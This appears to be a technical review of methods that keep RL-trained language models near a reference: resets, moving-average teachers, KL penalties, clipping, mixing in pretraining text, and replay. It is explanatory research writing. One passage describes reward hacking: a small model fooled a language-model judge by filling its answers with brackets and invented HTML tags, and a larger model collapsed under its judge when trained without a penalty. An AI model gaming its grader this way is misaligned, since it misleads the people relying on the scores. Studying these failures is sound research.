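In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that resets achieved something a smaller β could not on a summarisation task, contrary to the formula's prediction. They fine-tuned models on human-written summaries of Reddit posts and used a public 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries, which they used to train a proxy reward model for each policy. They then ran a variant of GRPO against the proxy, with the reference either frozen or reset every 200 steps. They also tested Trust Region DPO, a version of DPO with resets that Gorbatovski and colleagues introduced in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*.

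The table gives the percentage of cases in which the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to the dataset's reference summary.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| DPO, frozen reference | 45.9 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 71.6 |
| DPO, resets | 45.5 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 73.4 |
| GRPO, frozen reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
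| GRPO, resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets raised GRPO's score by 8 to 16 points on three models and lowered it by half a point on the fourth. They changed DPO's score by less than 2 points in either direction.

Weakening the penalty did not reproduce the gain from resets. On Pythia 1B, no value of β with a frozen reference matched resets when the researchers plotted the gold score against the KL from the starting model. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third and so on, which has the same sequence of optima as resets. This clearly beat a fixed β but still fell short of resets. The researchers also compared a frozen reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3. Five or six rounds at 0.3 have about the same optimum as one round at 0.06, and after 1,200 steps the proxy scores were similar, but the gold score was much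 higher with resets.

#### Why the route could matter

Ackermann and colleagues explain the difference by how the model gets to the optimum. They distinguish sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the model's weights causes a large drop in score, from flat ones. A sharp peak is more likely to be an error in the proxy, they argue, because the true reward should not change abruptly between similar answers. In their runs, each round went through the same stages:

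1. Just after a reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient becomes large.
2. The reward levels off.
3. With further training, the gradient shrinks. The model's sharpness falls with it, and the proxy becomes more accurate on the text the model now writes.
4. The next round starts from this region, and the new reference holds the model near it.

If β falls but the original reference is kept, the penalty still pulls the model towards the SFT model instead of the good region found in the previous round. The account also predicts that longer rounds help, and they did in tests with 1,500 steps in total, but rounds of 400 steps took too much compute to use throughout.

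The evidence for this mechanism is a correlation observed during training, and the supporting proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which text does not have. A simpler possible explanation is that the resets and the falling β did not have the same optimum in practice. The researchers used the standard penalty in TRL, an open-source training library. That penalty is added to the loss, not the reward, and the usual loss penalty has a different gradient from the one in the closed-form formula.

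The advantage shrank on a second task, AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions for which GPT-4.1-nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. Resets scored 17.4% against 16.9% for a plain KL penalty with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and 49.2% against 52.8% with a 3-billion one. With the 1.5-billion model, the researchers ran the whole pipeline three times, including the SFT stage and the reward model. Resets scored lower than the plain penalty in two runs, by 2.8 and 0.5 points, and higher by 3.9 points in the third, which had the highest scores overall. Resets do not yet look like a dependable improvement over a well-tuned fixed penalty.

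### A reference that follows slowly

A reset moves the reference in jumps. A moving-average reference shifts a little after every update:

new reference weights = (1 − a) · old reference weights + a · current model weights

At a = 1 the reference is always the current model, and at a = 0 it is frozen. For values in between, the original weights make up (1 − a)^k of the average after k updates. At a = 0.05 that share halves about every 14 updates and is 0.6% after 100, so the reference is soon mostly an average of the model's recent weights.

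Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, use such an average as the teacher in a loop without human-written problems or answers. People supply only short topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". Each round goes as follows:

1. The generator, which is either the teacher or a frozen copy of the starting model, writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer.
2. It solves the question again without seeing its earlier answer, and once more after paraphrasing it. The question stays only if all the answers agree.
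3. The program discards questions that the student, the model in training, already answers the same way every time.
4. The student answers the remaining questions. The teacher reads the student's text together with the generated reasoning and answer, and gives its own probabilities for every next token.
5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the teacher's weights follow.

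With no reward to weigh against the distance from the reference, the model is trained only to match the moving reference. *Beyond the Last Loop* shows that ordinary penalised RL approaches this kind of training as the penalty weight β grows without limit, because the reward stops mattering and the objective becomes pure imitation of the teacher. Sick and colleagues measure the distance with a divergence that cannot exceed about 0.50 nats per token at their settings, so one odd token in a faulty generated answer cannot dominate an update.

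They tested several rates on Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Rate a | Updates until the original weights' share halves | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37.5% |
| 1 (no averaging) | gone after one | 38.1% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 44.2% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 47.7% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 45.2% |

Without averaging, the loop barely improved the model. Sick and colleagues explain that one noisy batch changes the targets for the next, so errors reinforce themselves. A teacher that updates very slowly incorporates the student's improvements too late. Accuracy rose to 43.1% after three rounds and 47.7% after seven, then settled at 46.2% after both twelve and twenty. The standard deviation across three random seeds was 0.8 points, so the 1.5-point fall after round seven may be real, but the loop did not collapse.

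The teacher also made the loop tolerant of bad data. When the researchers switched off the filters and replaced 75% of the generated answers with wrong ones, accuracy fell by 1.9 points. With ordinary SFT on the same data, accuracy fell by 5.7 points, ending below that of the starting model.

Retention was mixed. After the model trained on topics from three benchmarks at once, its average score on four other benchmarks rose by 0.8 points, but its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 56.5 to 51.6. The MATH-500 score was 48.0 after training on general knowledge and common sense alone, and 64.1 after training on general knowledge and school maths. Averaging stabilised the training loop, but how much old ability the model kept depended on which topics people chose. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether a model's answers agree cannot catch a mistake it makes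 every time.

### Training without a penalty

Many recent models do not use a reference model in RL. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and the Olmo models among those that dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, adds GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and says that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. He argues that automatically checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than learned reward models, so the penalty slows learning for little benefit.

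Setting the penalty weight β to zero removes the starting model from the objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this "opens the door to catastrophic forgetting", but the model does not always drift far. Lambert shows a run in which the base version of OLMo-2-7B trained with β = 0 for about a million episodes. Its KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, while the reward kept rising. He calls this a healthy curve.

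#### What happens when a model grades the answers

The case for dropping the penalty depends heavily on the scorer. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and scored the answers with fixed rules or a language-model judge. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read the problem, the correct answer and the model's solution, and rated correctness from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on the test set, in per cent.

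| Training | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When rules graded the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When the judge graded them, the larger model lost nearly all its ability without a penalty and gained 18 points with one. The larger model started as a copy of its judge, so this experiment comes closer than most to a loop in which a model grades itself. Real self-grading would be harder, because this judge could see the correct answer. The 1.5B figures appear to come from single runs, and the researchers did not tune β for these tasks.

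The 0.5B model in these runs fooled the judge by filling its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags. A KL penalty limited this because such text is improbable under the reference model. This is some evidence that a penalty protects readability, but the gibberish here also made the answers wrong. The result doesn't show whether a penalty would prevent unreadable reasoning that leads to correct answers, which a checker rewards in full. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese doesn't show what happens without a penalty either. GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, includes a KL penalty in its original form, so a missing penalty may not have been the cause.

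Gradient regularisation, the last row of the table, is the researchers' own replacement for the penalty and needs no reference model. It favours flat peaks by penalising the squared size of the gradient. The program computes the gradient, moves the weights a little way along it, computes the gradient again on the same answers, and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one maths experiment, this raised the time for a weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in every column of the table and on AlpacaFarm at all three model sizes. However, it does not directly keep the model close to human text, because it does not measure distance from that text. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that it could steer a model towards a proxy error that happens to be flat.

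Training with rule-based rewards can also make a model worse at part of its task. On the harder MATH benchmark, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with such rewards and no penalty, and grouped the test questions by how often the starting model solved questions of that type. In the group it had solved 20–40% of the time, accuracy rose from 31.9% to 39.0% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 37.6% by step 1,000. In the easiest group, accuracy kept rising, from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy in the 20–40% group reached 41.8%.

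#### A penalty only at the start

Some developers apply a weak penalty only in the early steps. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained Gemma 4 E4B to write database queries. Without a penalty, the entropy of the model's choices, a measure of how varied they are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. In a second run, the penalty weight β was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero afterwards. Entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy kept rising well past the point where the first run had levelled off.

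At β = 0.005, the penalty cannot have meaningfully limited the model's distance from the reference, since it allows up to 200 nats if a correct query scores 1. It slowed early training, which gave the model time to try different solutions before settling on one. From step 80 onwards, no penalty kept the model close to the reference.

Developers have a further reason to drop the penalty when they train agents that take many actions on a computer. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks in a command-line terminal, with up to 64 tool calls per attempt. Starting from Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, they raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%. According to Lambert, who worked on the project, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0. Instabilities were absent in attempts with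 fewer than 5 turns and increased beyond 10 turns. In his account, such training is now limited by drift away from the policy that produced the samples, which a penalty toward the starting model does not address.

### Staying close to the policy that produced the samples

In RL on language models, the model that generates a batch of answers usually differs from the one being trained. The fast software used to generate text rounds numbers differently from the training software, and developers often use one batch for several updates. If the two models differ too much, the gradient estimated from the batch becomes unreliable. Many training recipes therefore limit the distance between the current model, π, and the model that generated the batch, μ.

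PPO and GRPO discourage large policy updates by clipping. They compare a token's probability under the current policy, π, with its probability under the policy that sampled it, μ. If the ratio π/μ leaves a fixed range and the update would push it further out, the token stops contributing to the gradient. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that this ratio is a bad measure of policy change for language models, because their vocabularies contain many rare tokens.

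| Token | Probability under μ | Probability under π | Ratio | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.00099 |
| Common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

With the range of 0.8 to 1.28 in their GRPO runs, clipping stops the rare token, whose change hardly matters, and lets the common one continue. DPPO, the method in the terminal-agent recipe, looks at the probability moved instead. With a threshold of 0.15 it ignores the rare token and stops the common one. Yao and colleagues replace this on-off rule with a gradual one. They multiply each token's gradient by

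1 − |π − μ| / δ

when the update moves π away from μ. The push weakens as the shift approaches the limit δ and reverses beyond it, which brings the token's probability back. When the update already moves π towards μ, the minus sign becomes a plus and the push grows stronger.

Yao and colleagues compared the methods in six settings, all using maths problems and a rule-based checker. Five settings used about 13,000 training problems, and the sixth, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, used 1,460 solvable ones. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training with no limit sometimes did very well, but performance dropped in three settings. With Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17. The gradual rule matched or beat the best alternative in all six. Penalties based on forward KL or total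 variation did worse, which the researchers attribute to the gradients these penalties produce.

A limit of this kind steadies training but does not keep the model close to human text, because μ changes with every batch. It is equivalent to resetting the reference after each batch. Suppose training applied a KL penalty with β = 1 toward the last batch's policy and reached the optimum every time. After 1,000 batches, the model would be where a single round at β = 0.001 toward the original reference would have taken it, and a penalty that weak barely constrains a model. In practice, one batch moves a model much less than the full distance to the optimum, so the drift is slower, but no term in the objective pulls the model back toward the SFT model or human-written text.

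## Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning

A KL penalty compares the trained model with its reference only on answers to the training prompts. During reinforcement learning (RL), developers can also train the model on documents from its original pretraining collection, which are unrelated to those prompts. The model then has to keep predicting ordinary human writing while it learns to earn more reward. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method for OpenAI's InstructGPT and named it PPO-ptx, after the RL algorithm PPO and pretraining.

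OpenAI mixed pretraining text into RL to undo a side effect of the training, which had made GPT-3 better at following customers' instructions but worse at reading comprehension and translation. Its researchers called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that a high tax would give people a reason to prefer more capable models without such training. OpenAI and the groups that later tried the method used learned reward models rather than having a model score its own answers.

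### The objective and one update

PPO-ptx maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y) − β · ln (π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ · E[ln π(d)]

The first average, over prompts x and the model's answers y, is the usual reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model ρ. The second is over documents d drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, and ln π(d) is the log-probability that the model being trained assigns to d. Maximising this second average is ordinary pretraining, which minimises the forward KL from the pretraining data to the model and requires no reward scores or sampled answers.

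GPT-3 had already trained on this kind of text, so the pretraining term should have only a weak effect at first. When RL updates make ordinary text less probable, the loss on the documents rises and its gradient counteracts the change. The term does not oppose updates that leave ordinary text as probable as before.

OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. The values look very different because β multiplies the log-ratio to the reference and γ multiplies the pretraining loss. On the reward model's scale, a difference of 1 between two answers means that labellers should prefer the better one about 73% of the time. An answer whose log-ratio is 10 nats loses 0.2 in reward, which corresponds to a 55% preference. If the code averages the pretraining loss over tokens, a rise of 0.1 nats per token lowers the objective by 2.78, which corresponds to a 94% preference. These conversions are rough because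 the effective weight also depends on how the code normalises PPO's own signal, so a γ of 27.8 may not suit another code base.

Before RL, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 for two passes over about 13,000 human demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. They used the resulting model as both the starting point for RL and the reference model for the KL penalty. They also tried mixes of 0% and 50%, and only the 10% mix stood out. However, the final models did not seem very sensitive to this choice.

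One round of RL then went as follows:

1. The model wrote one answer to each of 512 customer prompts.
2. A reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers, and the program subtracted the KL penalty at each token.
3. The program split the 512 answers into eight groups of 64.
4. For each group, it computed the PPO gradient, then the gradient of the pretraining loss. It multiplied the second by 27.8 and added both into the same buffer.
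5. It changed the weights using the sum before moving on to the next group, so each round had eight updates.

OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every answer, or 512 for each group of 64 answers. The full run used 256,000 answers and about 2 million pretraining examples over 500 rounds, for a total of 4,000 weight updates. It had only about 31,000 different prompts, so the model answered each one roughly eight times.

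Adding the two gradients before the step probably matters, because OpenAI trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. If OpenAI had alternated between separate steps for the two gradients, this rescaling would have cancelled much of the effect of γ.

### What the pretraining text restored

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on public benchmarks, with and without solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the results with solved examples ("few-shot") for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC consist of questions about a passage, and DROP's often require counting or arithmetic. All three are scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and the score is the share of correct choices. The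 translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| QuAC | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |

The PPO column shows the same training with γ = 0, so the KL penalty still applies. The PPO model scored 18 points lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 points lower on translation. Mixing in pretraining text recovered all of the lost points on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of them on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, PPO-ptx scored higher than GPT-3.

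The SFT column shows a separate baseline that OpenAI fine-tuned on the demonstrations for 16 passes, not the model from which RL started. Comparing the SFT and PPO columns therefore shows only roughly what RL alone did.

#### Where the loss remained

Without solved examples in the prompt, DROP scores stayed low. GPT-3 scored 27.53, the SFT baseline 15.79, PPO 13.08 and PPO-ptx 15.23. Most of the drop from GPT-3 to PPO happened during supervised fine-tuning, and mixing pretraining text into RL recovered little of the total loss.

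The answer format may explain part of the lower DROP score without examples. DROP expects a short answer such as "25 to 44", and a model trained to help customers may write a full sentence, which lowers its word-match score. With four example passages and their answered questions in the prompt, the SFT baseline scored slightly above GPT-3, so it could evidently still do the task once it was shown the expected format. SQuADv2 scores without examples were also lower, at 59.85 for PPO-ptx against 64.30 for GPT-3.

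#### Behaviour on plain text

Two tests of social bias show how well the pretraining text preserved the model's earlier behaviour. Each test measures how evenly the model divides probability between sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is called "he" or "she". A score of 1 means an even split.

| Test, with no instruction in the prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
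| Winogender, 175B | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs, 175B | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

On both tests and at all three model sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters), PPO-ptx scored within 0.01 of GPT-3, while PPO differed by more than 0.05. When the prompt asked for a respectful completion, the largest PPO-ptx model differed more from GPT-3, scoring 0.696 on Winogender against GPT-3's 0.796. This is what one would expect from the objective, which kept the model close to GPT-3 on ordinary text but allowed its responses to instructions to change.

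As far as OpenAI could measure, the pretraining text didn't make the model less useful to customers. Labellers liked the answers of PPO and PPO-ptx about equally, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

### Why a stronger KL penalty did not do the same

Raising β would have been a simpler remedy. Ouyang and colleagues tested this, along with a range of γ values, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and measured its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP and its reward on held-out prompts.

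| Sweep | SQuADv2 and DROP | Reward on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Raise γ, keep the KL penalty | Recovered at γ of 20 or more | Fell as γ rose, but only slightly at suitable values |
| Raise β to as much as 2.0, with γ = 0 | Never fully recovered | Fell sharply at large β |

The highest β was 100 times the default. In this sweep, the KL reference was the pretrained GPT-3 instead of the fine-tuned starting model. This should have favoured the penalty, because GPT-3 still had the abilities that OpenAI wanted to keep. Using the starting model as the reference gave similar results. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data itself was critical for keeping these abilities.

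The penalty may have failed because it measures distance only on answers to the training prompts, which seldom resembled the benchmarks. In OpenAI's breakdown of its customer prompts, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and only 2.6% asked questions about a supplied text. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on stories and emails can damage reading comprehension without adding much to the measured KL. If training shifted the model by 10 nats on questions about a supplied text and by nothing elsewhere, the average KL would rise by 0.26 nats, and at β = 0.02 the penalty would rise by 0.005. At β = 2.0 the increase would still be only about 0.5, and that β would suppress useful changes on the other 97% of prompts. Pretraining documents cover a much wider range of text, so this kind of damage is more likely to raise the loss on them.

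There are other possible explanations. The program estimates the KL penalty from sampled answers, so a very large β adds noise to the gradient, and noisy updates can damage unrelated abilities. The inference is also in some tension with the work of Shenfeld and colleagues (described by Lambert), who found a close correlation between forgetting and the KL divergence on the new task's prompts. However, they measured forward KL on models that had drifted by different amounts, while OpenAI penalised reverse KL. A quantity that predicts forgetting across many training runs may also not be a good one to penalise within a single run. Forward KL measurements from the β sweep would have helped to decide between these explanations, but OpenAI did not report them.

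#### The penalty was still needed

The KL penalty still helped when pretraining text was mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, β, and asked people to rate the answers from 1 to 7. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and peaked at about 0.01 to 0.02. They hardly depended on the exact value of γ, the weight on the pretraining text.

The reference-model penalty and the pretraining text seem to protect against different failures. With pretraining text but no penalty, the model can still learn to give answers that the reward model overrates, because learning to answer a customer's question oddly need not lower the probability it assigns to a web page or a book. Pretraining text mostly protects abilities that the RL prompts do not exercise.

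### What the method costs

#### Compute

Mixing in eight pretraining examples per answer doubled the training time. With four per answer, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training, so the model was still drifting from that text. Using 32 per answer gave better human ratings in preliminary tests but made training several times slower. OpenAI kept γ constant in these comparisons, so the larger ratios only made the estimate of the pretraining gradient less noisy, without giving it more weight.

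The whole PPO-ptx run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. If half of the 60 went to the pretraining text, processing that text used less than 1% as much compute as the original pretraining. Mixing in pretraining text may not double the compute in later RL. In the maths experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, generating the answers took over 100 times as long as a weight update, so extra gradient computation would make up a smaller share of the total when answers are long.

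In OpenAI's tests on the two smaller models, mixing in pretraining text (PPO-ptx) also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Plain PPO diverged at every rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶.

#### Reward and longer training

Reward on held-out prompts fell as γ rose, so setting γ too high gives up some of what RL was meant to achieve. At γ = 27.8 the reduction was small, and this value seemed to work for all three model sizes. γ affected some benchmarks more than others, so a value chosen on SQuADv2 and DROP may be too low to preserve another ability.

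The protection also weakened over time. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for 512,000 answers instead of 256,000, with three random seeds and a constant γ. Its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP began above GPT-3's, then declined and ended slightly below them. This matters for self-training loops, which may run for many more rounds, but the drop was small and was measured in only one small model. The researchers also found no benefit from training beyond 256,000 answers at this size, so they had little reason to look for a γ that would have protected the scores for longer.

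#### Truthfulness

Pretraining text pulls the model back toward everything in that text, including its errors. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The table shows the share of the largest models' answers that automatic graders judged true. The "instruction" prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
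|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions and answers | 0.284 | 0.755 | 0.712 |
| Instruction | 0.570 | 0.879 | 0.815 |
| Both | 0.438 | 0.944 | 0.610 |

PPO-ptx scored lower than PPO in all nine combinations of prompt and model size. With both parts of the prompt, the smallest model scored 0.807 with PPO and 0.322 with PPO-ptx, which is slightly below GPT-3 at the same size. Human graders also rated the smallest PPO-ptx model slightly less truthful than GPT-3 at that size, but they rated the other RL models more truthful than GPT-3.

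The results are more mixed when an answer must be informative as well as true, a standard that rules out replies like "I have no comment." The share of answers that met both criteria rose only under the instruction prompt, from 0.382 with PPO to 0.494 with PPO-ptx, and fell under the other two prompts. TruthfulQA's creators also pointed out to OpenAI that the automatic graders exaggerated the PPO models' gains, so part of the difference between PPO and PPO-ptx may be due to grading error.

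Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make undesirable behaviour more likely if the pretraining data contains it. They suggest filtering toxic text out of that data or adding synthetic instructions to it. Keeping a model close to human text can also preserve false statements, which would be harder to filter out because a document can contain one misconception among many correct facts.

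### What later developers did with the method

#### Early replications

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. They tested it on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. PPO lowered the score relative to the SFT model, and adding pretraining data made the drop smaller. They show the result as a bar chart, so its direction is clearer than its size. They describe their recommended recipe, PPO-max, as including a pretraining loss, but the chart lists PPO-max and PPO-ptx separately, so they presumably trained the PPO-max model in the chart without that loss.

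Another observation by Zheng and colleagues fits the idea that a KL penalty misses some damage. With a penalty weight of 0.05, RL clearly improved the answers while the KL from the original model stayed close to zero. If the KL was equally small for the model that lost points on C-Eval, the penalty measured almost none of the damage behind that drop. They do not connect the two results, and the models may have come from different runs.

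The KL penalty worked better for the Qwen team at Alibaba. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) reports that, with the team's reward model, a KL coefficient of 0.04 was enough to prevent losses on benchmarks of common sense and reading comprehension. It did not prevent losses in code and maths, so the team added pretraining gradients during RL. This worked only with much more pretraining data than RL data, in line with OpenAI's ratio of eight to one. Too large a coefficient on the pretraining gradients interfered with learning from the reward model, and too small a one hardly reduced the loss of ability.

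Qwen's result limits how far we can generalise from InstructGPT's sweep, where a larger β failed to protect reading comprehension. The two experiments used different reward models, training prompts and starting models, any of which could explain the disagreement.

#### Large models that did not need it

Anthropic reported in 2022 that RL from human feedback need not harm a large model's capabilities. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarises the study, which covered models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The smaller models got worse on standard language benchmarks, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on nearly all of them without any pretraining gradients. Anthropic's KL penalty was also very weak, with a weight of 0.001 according to Zheng and colleagues.

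Model size alone cannot explain the difference from OpenAI's results. Plain PPO lowered GPT-3's few-shot SQuADv2 score by about 11 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10 at 6 billion and 18 at 175 billion, so the largest model lost the most. The two companies used different prompts, human feedback and benchmarks. Since neither varied these factors systematically, their results show that the loss depends on the whole training setup, and a developer cannot rule it out from a model's size.

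#### Substitutes for the pretraining corpus

PPO-ptx requires the pretraining data, which many developers who work with openly released models do not have. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) computes the extra loss on the supervised fine-tuning dataset instead, because the original data was unavailable. A fine-tuning set contains prompts and answers and covers far less of the language than a pretraining corpus, so the loss keeps the model close to a certain way of answering rather than to the language more broadly.

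The paper's training setup also combines a changing KL reference with a fixed fine-tuning dataset. The reference is the SFT model in the first iteration and the previously trained checkpoint in later ones, so the penalty alone would let drift accumulate across iterations. The loss on the dataset keeps pulling the model toward that data however often the reference changes, which is an advantage over the penalty in a long self-training loop. How much drift this loss prevents depends on γ and on whether the data covers the abilities at risk.

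A similar term can support direct preference optimisation (DPO). Lambert describes a version that adds

−α · ln π(w) / |w|

to the loss, where w is the preferred answer, |w| its length in tokens and α a weight. Standard DPO does not react when both answers in a pair become less probable by the same factor. This term does. If the log-probability of a 50-token preferred answer falls from −50 to −60, the term rises by 0.2 · α. It protects only the preferred answers, though, and it counts as a human-grounded anchor only if people wrote them.

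#### Training recipes of 2025 and 2026

It is hard to tell from public sources whether today's large training pipelines still mix in pretraining text. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert lists pretraining gradients among several tools for controlling optimisation and names only InstructGPT as a model that used them. He offers these tools as examples of what particular developers did, not as methods that should work in every setup. His choice of example is weak evidence of what companies do, especially since many do not publish their full recipes.

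Papers from 2025 mostly treat PPO-ptx as a predecessor. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) lists it among earlier ways of combining RL with other training signals, and argues that such methods do not guarantee that a model keeps its performance outside the target domain. OpenAI's own results support that objection, since PPO-ptx did not fully restore performance on DROP or translation. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists newer proposals, including averaging the weights from before and after RL and training on supervised and preference objectives together. In the simple case that paper tested, merging two models unexpectedly did not reduce forgetting, so newer methods are not automatically better.

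The case for any explicit anchor has also weakened. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with RL on automatically checkable tasks and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks. In Lambert's summary, RL improved performance on the target tasks at least as much as fine-tuning and caused substantially less forgetting. The proposed reason is that RL trains on text the model already produces, so it can shift probability toward better answers without pulling it away from older abilities. Fine-tuning on answers from elsewhere would have to redistribute probability to cover them.

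InstructGPT's plain PPO version also trained on its own samples, with an added KL penalty, and still lost 18 points on SQuADv2, so training on a model's own text does not by itself prevent forgetting. The amount of forgetting may depend on whether the reward comes from a learned reward model, which favors a general style of answering, or an automatic checker, which rewards only correct results. *Retaining by Doing* used only checkable rewards in its experiments, so it did not test this comparison.

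## Replaying human demonstrations during self-training

PPO-ptx replays pretraining documents, which are unrelated to the training prompts. Developers can instead store human demonstrations (prompts paired with human-written answers) and mix some into every round of self-training. The model then keeps training on human answers to the same kind of prompt it is rewarded for answering.

Replay has been tested on dialogue agents that earn a task score by talking to each other, in a self-training loop with no scorer, and in RL with an automatic checker or a learned reward model. In SPIN and LUFFY, the two recent methods with the fullest results on language models, another language model wrote the stored answers, so their results show how replay works but not how well human-written text keeps a model from drifting.

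### What a replay buffer does

A replay buffer stores prompts and human answers. At each step, the training program draws some examples from the buffer, and the model generates answers for the rest of the batch. The program scores the generated answers and applies the usual RL loss to them. It usually applies a supervised loss to the stored answers, which is the negative log-probability of the human answer multiplied by a weight α. Developers can also alternate whole batches, running several RL updates and then one supervised update.

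With h for the distribution of human answers, the supervised loss is again the forward KL plus the entropy of the data:

−E_h[ln π(y)] = KL(h‖π) + H(h), where H(h) = −E_h[ln h(y)]

Suppose people give answer X 70% of the time and Y 30%, while the model has drifted to 90% and 10%. The loss is 0.76 nats, of which 0.61 is the entropy of the human answers and 0.15 is the forward KL.

A replay buffer contains only a sample of human answers. Suppose people answer a prompt with either X or Y, but the buffer contains only X. If the model gives X a probability of 0.9, the loss on that example is −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, and it keeps falling until the model always answers X. Replay then removes Y, although it is meant to preserve the variety of human answers. A large buffer reduces this problem because the network has to learn patterns that many examples share.

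If the replay buffer is small, its examples repeat until the model memorises them. A run of 2,000 steps with 32 replayed examples per step draws 64,000 examples in total. The model would train on each example about 64 times with a buffer of 1,000, but on most of them once or not at all with a buffer of 100,000. The supervised gradient at each token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the stored token. Once p is close to 1 across the buffer, replay has almost no effect, and the model can drift on other text while the loss on the buffer stays near zero. Developers can detect this drift by measuring the loss on held-out human examples.

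Stored examples can also lose value as the model improves. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) point out that samples the model generated early in a loop become too easy, and they propose regularly checking the stored samples and retiring those the model has little uncertainty about. This makes sense for self-generated problems, but retiring human answers this way could let the model drift from human data. A human answer that the model already predicts well has little effect now, but it would pull the model back if later rounds made that answer less likely.

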